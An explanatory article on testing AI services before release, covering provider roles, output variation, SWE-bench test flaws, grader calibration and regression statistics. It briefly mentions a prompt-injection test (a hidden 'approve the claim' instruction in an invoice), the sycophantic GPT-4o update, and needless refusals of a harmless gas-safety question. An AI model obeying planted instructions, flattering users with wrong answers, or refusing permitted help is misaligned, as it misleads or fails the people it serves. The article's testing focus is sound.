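# Quality testing of AI models and services before release, and which provider is responsible for it

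## The companies behind an AI service

Quality testing of an AI service means checking a new or changed AI model, or a product built on one, before users get it. Testers compare the new version with the one already in use and with written conditions for release, and the organisation can hold it back or repair it if it falls short. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, where the same input usually returns the same output and developers can keep every component at a known version. Services built on large language models, which write text by predicting it a fragment at a time, often give different answers to the same input, and companies other than the developer can change their components.

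An invented example shows the usual arrangement. An insurer offers its policyholders a claims assistant, where they can ask about cover and report damage by chat. The software firm that built the assistant has no language model of its own, so it pays for access to one through a managed AI platform. The platform's operator provides access to the model, but another company trained it. The service runs on a cloud company's machines.

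### One request, from the screen and back

A policyholder types that a pipe has burst under the sink and asks if the policy covers the kitchen floor. The text goes first to the software firm's application, which places it in a longer text called the prompt, along with standing instructions, the earlier conversation and descriptions of tools that the model can call, such as a lookup of the customer's claim. The application also searches the insurer's documents and adds the passages that match best, a step known as retrieval. The harness is everything that a developer adds to a model: prompts, tools, memory and settings.

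The software firm can change any part of the harness, which may change the answer. The insurer can also change the answer without touching the software, because the same search returns different passages once its staff upload a new edition of the home policy. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, that a second request after such a change does not repeat the first, even if the user typed identical words.

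The prompt then goes to the platform, where a gateway checks the software firm's credentials and spending limit and may screen the text for misuse. A router chooses which model version and data centre will handle the request, and on some platforms it sends questions that look easy to a cheaper model. Every request from the claims assistant opens with the same standing instructions, so the platform can store the model's intermediate calculations for that opening in a cache and reuse them. The platform's operator sets the rules for the gateway, router and cache, and the software firm may be unable to see those rules.

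The model's maker supplies the weights, the many numbers set by training that make up most of a trained model. In this example, though, the platform's operator chooses the program that runs them on the servers. The operator can store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which engineers call quantisation, or spread the work over several processors. There are many such choices. For example, according to its documentation, the open-source serving program vLLM labels each deployment with a string that reflects the model's identity, vLLM's own version, the split across processors, the quantisation settings and the routine for one of the model's main calculations. The cloud company can also replace the hardware underneath.

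The platform may filter the model's output before the application receives it. If the output is a call to the claim lookup, the application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt through the same path again. This may happen several times before the policyholder sees a reply. The application also contains the rules for malformed output, retries and timeouts. Hydari and Iqbal list these rules as a separate source of variation because they can turn the same model output into different actions.

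### The AI Controls Matrix and its five roles

The AI Controls Matrix gives each of these companies a name. It is a free catalogue of measures for securing and governing AI systems, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Each entry, or control, is something an organisation should do, such as commission an independent audit every year. Control CCC-02 covers quality testing. The first version, presented in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), had 243 controls. The current version, 1.1, was released in June 2026 and has 247 controls in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) explains that the matrix includes all of the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already follows the cloud catalogue can extend its existing work to AI.

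Adopting the matrix is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and buyers can ask for such a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a public register in which suppliers list their own assessment against the matrix or the result of an outside audit, and recommends the register to procurement teams. The insurer could make adopting the matrix a term of its contract with the software firm.

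The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles, and version 1.1 keeps them. A model provider develops, trains and distributes AI models, including fine-tuned ones, which have had further training for a narrower purpose. An orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that connects models to an organisation's systems and governs their use. An application provider builds the product that people use. An AI customer uses AI services, platforms or applications. In the example this is the insurer, though the definition would also fit the software firm in its dealings with the platform. A cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure. Four of the definitions also make the organisation responsible for putting controls in place. The definition of the model provider only describes its work, although the Alliance publishes a separate volume of guidelines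 for that role too.

Other bodies divide the roles differently. The shared responsibility framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) has a separate role for data providers, which the matrix lacks.

One company can hold several roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models, serves them to outside developers through a programming interface (API), and runs ChatGPT, so it is model provider, orchestrated service provider and application provider at once. A role can also move from one company to another while the model stays the same. Anthropic trains the Claude models, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, serves them on its own platform, Bedrock. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a second way to use Claude through AWS, in which Anthropic manages the infrastructure and AWS handles billing and sign-in. If a software firm switches from Bedrock to the newer service, Anthropic remains its model provider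 and AWS still invoices it, but its orchestrated service provider changes from AWS to Anthropic.

Many more companies can host a model when it is open-weight, meaning its maker lets others download the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi-K2-0905 and serves it. DeepInfra, Parasail and other firms that had no part in training the model also serve it.

### The nearest terms in European law

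The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, instead distinguishes organisations that bring a system to market under their own name from those that use it. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A downstream provider is a provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

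| Role in the matrix | Nearest term in the Act | Where they do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The Act's term leaves out narrow, single-purpose models, and covers a company that had others develop the model |
| Orchestrated service provider | None of its own | The operator may be a provider, a downstream provider or neither, depending on what it sells under its own name |
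| Application provider | Downstream provider | The Act looks to the name on the product as well as to who built it |
| AI customer | Deployer | A customer that launches a commissioned system under its own name can be a provider |
| Cloud service provider | None | Renting out machines does not by itself make a company a provider or deployer |

The provider of the claims assistant can differ between the two schemes. If the software firm sells the assistant as its own product, the firm is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer commissions the assistant and launches it under its own brand, the insurer fits the Act's definition of a provider and takes on the duties that follow, while the matrix still treats the software firm as the application provider. A contract that uses the word "provider" without saying which scheme it follows leaves unclear which company it means.

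### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model does not produce a sentence in one step. For each position it computes a score for every token, a word or piece of a word, in a fixed vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

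where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer can often choose. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-support system with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the software looks up the order with a probability of 64%, passes the case to a person with 20%, asks for clarification with 14% and denies the request with 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first figure to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts it to 45%. At the middle setting, then, more than a third of runs begin with something other than the likeliest step. Each selected token feeds into the next calculation, so a single early draw can send two runs of the claims assistant to different actions.

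On ordinary servers, the same request can produce different texts even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which engineers sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

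The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can alter its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the final digit can reverse their ranking. The policyholder's answer may therefore depend on how busy the platform is. When the Thinking Machines engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time for a job rose from 26 seconds to 42.

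Caches are another source of variation in outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending requests one at a time, which ruled out batch effects. With the cache off, the outputs repeated token for token. Reusing stored calculations changed how much of a request the server computed in one pass, and the outputs could then differ. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by as much as 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. That maximum doesn't show the size of a typical shift, but a shift that large could hide the difference between two versions of a model.

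### How a service changes while the weights stay the same

Rounding makes a model's answers vary around a steady pattern, but the pattern itself can also change without new training. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises customers that the weights behind each model name stay fixed, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic around them can change. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic says they are the most likely explanation when a customer notices a change in a previously stable model.

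Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, measured such shifts from outside. Their monitor sends a service 800 very short requests from a fixed set, records how the answers are distributed, and repeats this every few hours to see if the distribution has changed. They first tested it on models they hosted themselves, altering one thing at a time. When they changed only the serving program or only the numerical precision, the next check detected it. They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905 at several hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service showed no change, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's detected one. The following month the monitor flagged Parasail's service, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The method detects that answers have changed, but not whether they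 have become worse.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the system fingerprint, a label that OpenAI attaches to its responses. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations over two months under six model names. None of the names kept a configuration stable enough to tie a test result to, not even those that carry a date and are meant to stay fixed. Many of the changes may have had no visible effect, since a numerical adjustment to the servers is enough to alter the fingerprint.

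A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the fault to a training update that put too much emphasis on users' immediate approval, and withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the model kept the same name throughout, and that researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

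## What quality testing covers

CCC-02, the quality testing control in the AI Controls Matrix, requires an organisation to test and approve changes through a defined process that includes baselines, testing and release standards. The baseline is the record of the approved version, and the release standard is the written conditions that the new version, or candidate, must meet.

For the claims assistant, the software firm would record the model version, the standing instructions, the search settings and the edition of the insurer's policy documents. The Cloud Security Alliance lists similar items under a related control, CCC-06, along with training data, infrastructure and access settings. These items all describe configuration, and the platform can change in ways that the firm's configuration records would not show, so the firm should also keep the approved version's answers to a fixed set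 of test questions. A release standard might then require the assistant to answer at least 95% of the test questions about cover correctly, to answer nine in ten within eight seconds and to have no known critical security flaw.

### Kinds of test

Under the guidance on CCC-02, organisations in every role should set minimum thresholds and document how they carry out unit, integration, regression and user acceptance tests.

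A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. For the function in the claims assistant that picks the claim number out of a message, a unit test supplies "my claim is HC-20418, thanks" and checks that the function returns HC-20418. An integration test checks that components work together. When the model requests a claim lookup, for example, the test confirms that the application runs it for the right customer and adds the result to the next prompt. A regression test repeats a task that the approved version did acceptably, to check whether the candidate does it worse. The burst-pipe question belongs in the regression set, as does a test for every fault the firm has already fixed. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use the product or be accountable for it try it out. The insurer's claims handlers might run fifty old cases through the assistant and decide whether they would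 accept it.

Unit tests rarely call the model, so an assistant with a new model version can pass all of them and still give worse answers. Regression tests on complete answers are much more likely to reveal the change.

The guidance also makes security tests part of every change. Its examples are static code analysis, which searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it, and vulnerability scanning, which checks installed components against lists of known flaws. It recommends automating tests through continuous integration, where software runs them each time a developer submits a change. Under the guidance, organisations should also log results so that a reader can trace them to the change. If the software firm rewrites the standing instructions, its records should link the new wording to the test questions, the answers, the scores and the person who approved the release.

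The general guidance names thresholds for code quality, vulnerabilities and test coverage (usually the share of the code that the tests run). The software firm could meet all three even if its assistant misread the flood exclusion in every policy. The guidance for particular roles covers more, such as accuracy and fairness thresholds for model providers, but an organisation still needs its own list of the qualities that matter in an answer.

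### The qualities of an AI service

The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 offers a starting list of what quality testing covers. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023), and a second is in preparation. National standards bodies finished voting on the draft in March 2026. The draft text is available as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), published by CEN, the European standards committee.

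The draft sorts the quality of an AI product under nine headings: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Most entries under these headings come from ISO/IEC 25010, the general standard for software. The additions for AI include robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm. The AI standard also changes a note on functional correctness, the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision needed. According to the new note, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A tester therefore measures how often an AI service gives correct results and decides whether that is often enough.

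| Quality | Nearest entry in the draft | A test of the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Functional correctness | Compare its decisions on 400 cover questions with those of experienced claims handlers |
| Consistency | No entry of its own | Ask the burst-pipe question 20 times and count how often the decision changes |
| Robustness | Robustness, under reliability | Repeat the questions with spelling mistakes, or while the claim lookup returns an error |
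| Fairness | Part of "societal and ethical risk mitigation" | Change only the policyholder's name and compare the decisions |
| Latency | Time behaviour, under performance efficiency | Measure the wait for a complete reply under the load of the busiest hour |
| Cost | Resource utilization is the closest | Add up the tokens and tool calls in a finished conversation |

Consistency means reaching the same decision each time, since the wording of any such service will vary between runs. The draft defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests can establish, so testers have to name the circumstances they care about. Fairness appears in a separate model for quality in use, which covers how a product affects people where they use it. Cost is easy to overlook because users don't see it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists sudden rises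 in a model's running costs among the risks of an update, along with lower accuracy and worse fairness. A candidate that looks up the claim three times before each reply may be more accurate than the approved version but slower and more expensive.

The technical specification TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to test AI systems, which the quality model does not. It takes test processes, documentation and test design methods from an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, and explains how to use each for AI. It also adds specialist tests for data quality and for AI models. For the claims assistant, a data quality test could check that the searchable documents include the current home policy and leave out the edition it replaced.

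The specification takes a risk-based approach, in which testers first identify what could go wrong and then choose tests for those risks. Telling a policyholder that the policy covers a loss when it doesn't could cost that person thousands of pounds, while a clumsy greeting does little harm. The firm should therefore write many more test questions about exclusions than about tone. A separate part of the series will cover systems that turn text prompts into text, which would fit the assistant more closely. In January 2026, *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, from the testing and certification company SGS, listed that part as still under development.

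### Safety evaluation, security testing and other neighbours

Quality testing overlaps with several related activities, because ISO/IEC 25059 counts safety and security as qualities and CCC-02 includes security tests. It differs from them mainly in purpose.

Safety evaluators test whether a model could cause serious harm, including through uses its developer never intended. A baseline matters less in these evaluations, because a model that gives useful help with building a weapon is unacceptable even if its predecessor gave the same help. Security testers check how a system responds to deliberate attacks. For example, they might upload a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to approve the claim and see whether the assistant follows it.

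Public benchmarking runs many models on the same published tasks. The results can help the software firm shortlist models, but they do not show how well the assistant reads this insurer's policies. Auditors examine evidence that an organisation followed its own rules, and they may find the testing process sound even though the product is mediocre. Monitoring begins after release and uses real traffic, so it can find faults that no tester thought of, but only once users have encountered them.

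Some failures fall near these borders. Suppose a policyholder writes that the insurer will pay for a leak that went on for months, and the assistant warmly agrees, although the policy excludes gradual damage. The policyholder gives the reply five stars. The wrong answer is a quality failure, but a test that relied on star ratings would count it as a success. A real example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which emphasized users' immediate approval. If such flattery encouraged somebody to do something dangerous, it would also be a matter for safety evaluation.

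A correct answer that takes 90 seconds still fails on latency. A policyholder with water coming through the ceiling may have given up on the chat by then. If the delay occurs only in heavy traffic, a test that sends one request at a time will miss it. The firm can simulate heavy traffic before release or wait for monitoring to reveal the problem afterward.

A needless refusal can count as good behaviour in one kind of test and bad behaviour in another. If a policyholder asks how to turn off the gas near the leak and the assistant declines because the question mentions gas, a safety evaluation that counts only harmful replies would score this as a pass, even though the service has failed the policyholder. Testers can catch such cases by including harmless questions that sound dangerous alongside questions the assistant should refuse.

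### Deciding whether an answer is right

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a function that adds two numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. The oracle problem arises when the right output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to establish. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, explains why this problem is so severe for language models. Many different answers to one question can be acceptable, the same prompt can produce different texts, and developers often state requirements as loosely as "be helpful".

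Testers have several partial remedies, and most test sets need more than one. The cheapest is an executable check, a program that inspects the output at almost no cost and applies the same rule every time. It can confirm that the assistant looked up an insurance claim before stating its progress, or that a payout equals the loss minus the excess (the part the policyholder pays). However, it checks only what its author thought to specify, and the author may specify too much.

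### How tests reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Most AI developers used to report their scores on it. A model receives the description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a repair, or patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

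They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task's tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer happened to have written, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single missing solution in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

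OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full set, and the unaudited tasks may include more. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered the full set by asking two language models whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable correct patch. Both models answered yes for 23% of the tasks. The study then had a model loosen the tests on those tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may be wrong patches that the looser tests let through, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the study applied the same procedure to tasks that neither model had flagged.

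Tests can also accept work that is wrong. *TestJack* (2026) re-examined 805 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified and showed that 61 (7.6%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, the figure was 29.2%. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too weak.

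The software firm could easily make the same mistakes. A check that looks for the phrase "subject to a £250 excess" fails the equally correct "you pay the first £250 yourself". A check that looks only for the number 250 passes "we will add £250 to your payment". The firm should try each check on several correct answers with different wording and a few deliberately wrong ones before letting it stop a release.

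### Reference answers, related questions and rubrics

When a program can't judge the output alone, testers may compare it with a reference answer that someone who knows the subject wrote in advance. For the burst-pipe question, a claims handler might write that the policy covers the kitchen floor but not the pipe itself, and that the policyholder pays the first £250. Comparing the texts word for word would reject almost every good reply, so testers compare the facts in them. References go out of date. If the insurer raises the excess to £300, a correct assistant fails the test until someone updates the reference answer.

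A model may also have seen public reference answers in training, which can make its score less reliable. OpenAI's February audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The company concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test set. The software firm can reduce this risk by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

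Metamorphic testing needs no reference answer. Testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. If f is the system and x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, a metamorphic relation has the form

if R_in(x₁, x₂) holds, then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold

where R_in is the relation between the inputs and R_out the relation between the outputs. If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, for instance, the assistant should reach the same decision on both. The decision should also stay the same when the tester changes only the policyholder's name, which makes the method useful for testing fairness. Other changes should alter the answer. Raising the excess by £100 should lower the payout by £100, so long as the loss is larger than the new excess and the policy's upper limit doesn't apply.

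*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. The researchers programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, all now old, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms arose because it is hard to change language in a controlled way. For example, a program that swaps "flood" for "leak" as a near-synonym may have changed what the policy covers. The method also cannot detect errors that an assistant makes in the same way every time, because both answers agree. It works best as a supplement to testing against labelled answers. In this study, it found 11% of the failures that such testing had missed.

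For longer answers, testers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with a definition of each score. The criteria for the claims assistant could be that the reply states whether the policy covers the loss, names the relevant clause, gives the excess and doesn't promise payment before an inspection. Leaving out the definitions can make scoring less accurate. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced their detailed instructions with one paragraph that listed the four possible scores without defining them, their two models found 72% of the known faulty tasks, down from 81%, and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound tasks, up from 3%.

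Experts are well suited to applying the rubric to questions that call for judgment, such as whether the assistant explained an exclusion fairly, but their time is expensive and they make mistakes. Three software engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, and they missed faults that OpenAI later found. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and OpenAI sent their disagreements for further investigation. Few application providers could afford this for every release. Experts are therefore most useful for settling disputed cases and for marking a smaller sample, which testers can use to check a cheaper grader.

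### Model graders and how to correct them

The cheaper grader is usually another language model, which takes the question, the answer and the rubric and outputs a judgment. It can mark thousands of answers in an hour, but it also makes errors that do not average out, however many it marks.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the errors of their two graders on 206 tasks with known labels. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks as faulty, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18%. When a task counted as faulty only if both graders flagged it, the pair wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks and still found 89% of the faulty ones. Verdicts also varied between runs, as repeating the same instructions on a separate set of 138 tasks changed the joint verdict on six.

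Testers can correct a score if they know the grader's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. To estimate them, people mark a sample of answers by hand, the calibration set, and compare their marks with the grader's. Let p be the true share of correct answers. The grader accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so the share it accepts is

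observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect tests and add a method for calculating its margin of error. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 accepts 82% of the claims assistant's answers. The estimated share of correct answers is then p = (0.82 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.67 / 0.80, or about 84%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 838 are correct. The grader accepts 796 of those and 24 of the 162 wrong ones, for a total of 820.

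In this example the raw score is slightly too low. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true score is 75%, and below that the raw score is too high. An assistant that is right half the time would receive 55%. The grader's mistakes also multiply differences between scores by 0.80, the denominator, so a real drop of five points appears as a drop of four. The correction restores the size of the difference but adds uncertainty from the calibration set. With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the corrected 84% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

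A weak grader makes this worse, because the denominator approaches zero as the grader approaches guesswork. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also describes the danger, in regression testing, of calibrating the grader once on the approved version's answers and reusing the result for the candidate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid for a different set of answers if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. But one model's mistakes may be harder for a grader to spot than another's. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Reusing a calibration in that subject produced a confident result that wrongly showed the better model as worse.

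The same thing could happen to the claims assistant. Suppose the approved version's true score is 84% and the candidate's is 82%, but the candidate's wrong answers are so persuasive that the grader rejects only 65% of them. The grader then accepts 84.2% of the candidate's answers. Correcting this figure with the grader's error rates on the approved version gives 86.5%, so a two-point decline looks like an improvement. To avoid this, the software firm has to mark a sample of answers from both versions by hand and compare the grader's error rates on each before it relies on the corrected scores.

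## How to tell a real drop in quality from chance

Suppose the software firm has corrected for its grader's errors, and the new version of the claims assistant still scores three points below the approved one. The new version may be worse, or the drop may be due to chance in the selection of questions and tokens. The firm can use statistics to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop this large, and how many questions it needs to detect a real one.

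### The functional baseline

The comparison needs a fixed set of inputs. In its guidelines for control CCC-06, the Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to keep a functional baseline, a set of representative inputs with their expected outputs. Before approving an update, providers should run every updated model on this baseline, record the deviations, and send significant ones for further review. The Alliance also advises organisations in every role to set a materiality threshold, the size of deviation that warrants investigation or rollback, but lets each organisation choose the figure.

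The software firm could build its baseline from 1,000 real questions, each paired with the decision an experienced claims handler would give. If 40% of policyholders' questions concern water damage, about 40% of the baseline questions should too. The firm should also keep the approved version's result on each question, because the most efficient comparison requires more than an overall score.

Next month's policyholders will ask questions that are not in the test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought much of the method below to language models, therefore treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (the score on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (the score across all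 similar questions). The insurer needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Score each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and let p be the true pass rate. A score lies 1 − p from the average with probability p, and p from it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

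SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model's measured pass rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true rate about 95% of the time. For a pass rate of 70% on 400 questions, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

If the two versions answer separate samples of n questions each, their variances add:

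SE of the difference = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

If two versions each answer 1,000 questions, with pass rates of 70% and 67%, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. Two equally good versions would show a drop of three points or more about 7% of the time.

### Giving both versions the same questions

Much of that luck cancels out if both versions answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Let b be the share of questions that only the approved version passes, and c the share that only the candidate passes. The candidate's score minus the approved version's is −1 on the first group, +1 on the second and 0 everywhere else. The average difference is c − b, and its standard error is

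SE of the paired difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of 1,000 questions, with the approved version right on 90 of them and the candidate right on the other 60. The drop is still three points, but the standard error is now 1.2 points instead of 2.1. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a fair coin tossed 150 times gives 90 or more heads less than 1% of the time.

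In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided form of this test to compressed models at Amazon. On some 25,000 benchmark questions, rerunning the same Llama model on the same machines changed 1.3% of marks from right to wrong or wrong to right. Changing the hardware or serving setup raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no detectable loss of accuracy. One lower-precision setting changed 9.0% of marks and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests. Another changed almost as many marks, 8.7%, but did not lower accuracy.

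Simple cut-offs handle these last two cases badly. A rule against changing more than 5% of marks would reject both settings, and a rule that allows drops of up to two points would accept both.

### How many questions a test needs

A test for a drop in quality can raise a false alarm or miss a real drop. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a stated size. The right figures depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

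Because the firm is looking only for a decline, it can use a one-sided test. To keep false alarms to 5%, it raises the alarm only when the measured drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For a real drop of size δ to cross that line 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. If V is the variance for one question, the standard error is √(V / n), and solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / δ² ≈ 6.18 × V / δ²

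For a fall from 70% to 67% measured on separate samples, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.431, so each version needs about 2,960 tasks. If both versions run the same tasks and their scores differ on 15% of them, V is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149, and about 1,020 tasks are enough.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the disagreement rate, which the firm has to estimate from earlier runs. At 5% the firm would need about 340 tasks, and at 30% about 2,050. Miller's example, a two-sided test for a three-point difference, requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new test sets contain at least 1,000. With only 400 questions and 15% disagreement, the firm could reliably detect only drops of about 4.8 points or more.

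Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that both versions always pass or always fail, since these don't help detect a decline. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 received the same mark every time. Removing these stable questions cut the set almost in half and kept 86% of the changed marks for one compressed model. However, the smaller set is no longer representative, so the firm would still need its full baseline to report how often the assistant is right.

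Official guidance mostly gives principles rather than numbers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, and one of the draft's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and recommends choosing the numbers of questions and trials to balance statistical power against budget. The NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results.

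### Fixed thresholds and non-inferiority margins

A release standard often sets a fixed threshold, such as a measured drop of no more than three points, that does not account for the margin of error. If the candidate and the current version disagree on 15% of 400 questions, a candidate that is really four points worse would pass three times in ten.

Some teams instead release a candidate unless the test finds a statistically significant decline. This is worse because smaller tests miss more declines and let more bad candidates through. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is not evidence that two methods are equivalent.

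A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The firm chooses a margin, the largest decline it can accept, and releases the candidate only if the data rule out anything worse. To check this, it adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop and confirms that the total is below the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the three rules in simulations. Each simulated test had 32 slices, such as languages or customer groups, with 512 examples in each. The candidate declined by slightly more than the margin on one slice and was better than the old model on the others.

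| Release rule | Measured drop of one point on 400 questions, with a three-point limit | How often the harmful candidate passed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop is within the limit | Passes | 41% |
| No significant sign of a drop beyond the limit | Passes, since the data also fit a gain of 2.2 points | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | Fails, since the data also fit a drop of 4.2 points | 2.6% |

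The same one-point drop on 2,000 questions would pass the non-inferiority test, because the data would rule out drops larger than about 2.4 points. The rule is very strict when the test is small. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 examples of each handwritten digit, and the rule rejected every candidate, including some that were more accurate on average than the old model.

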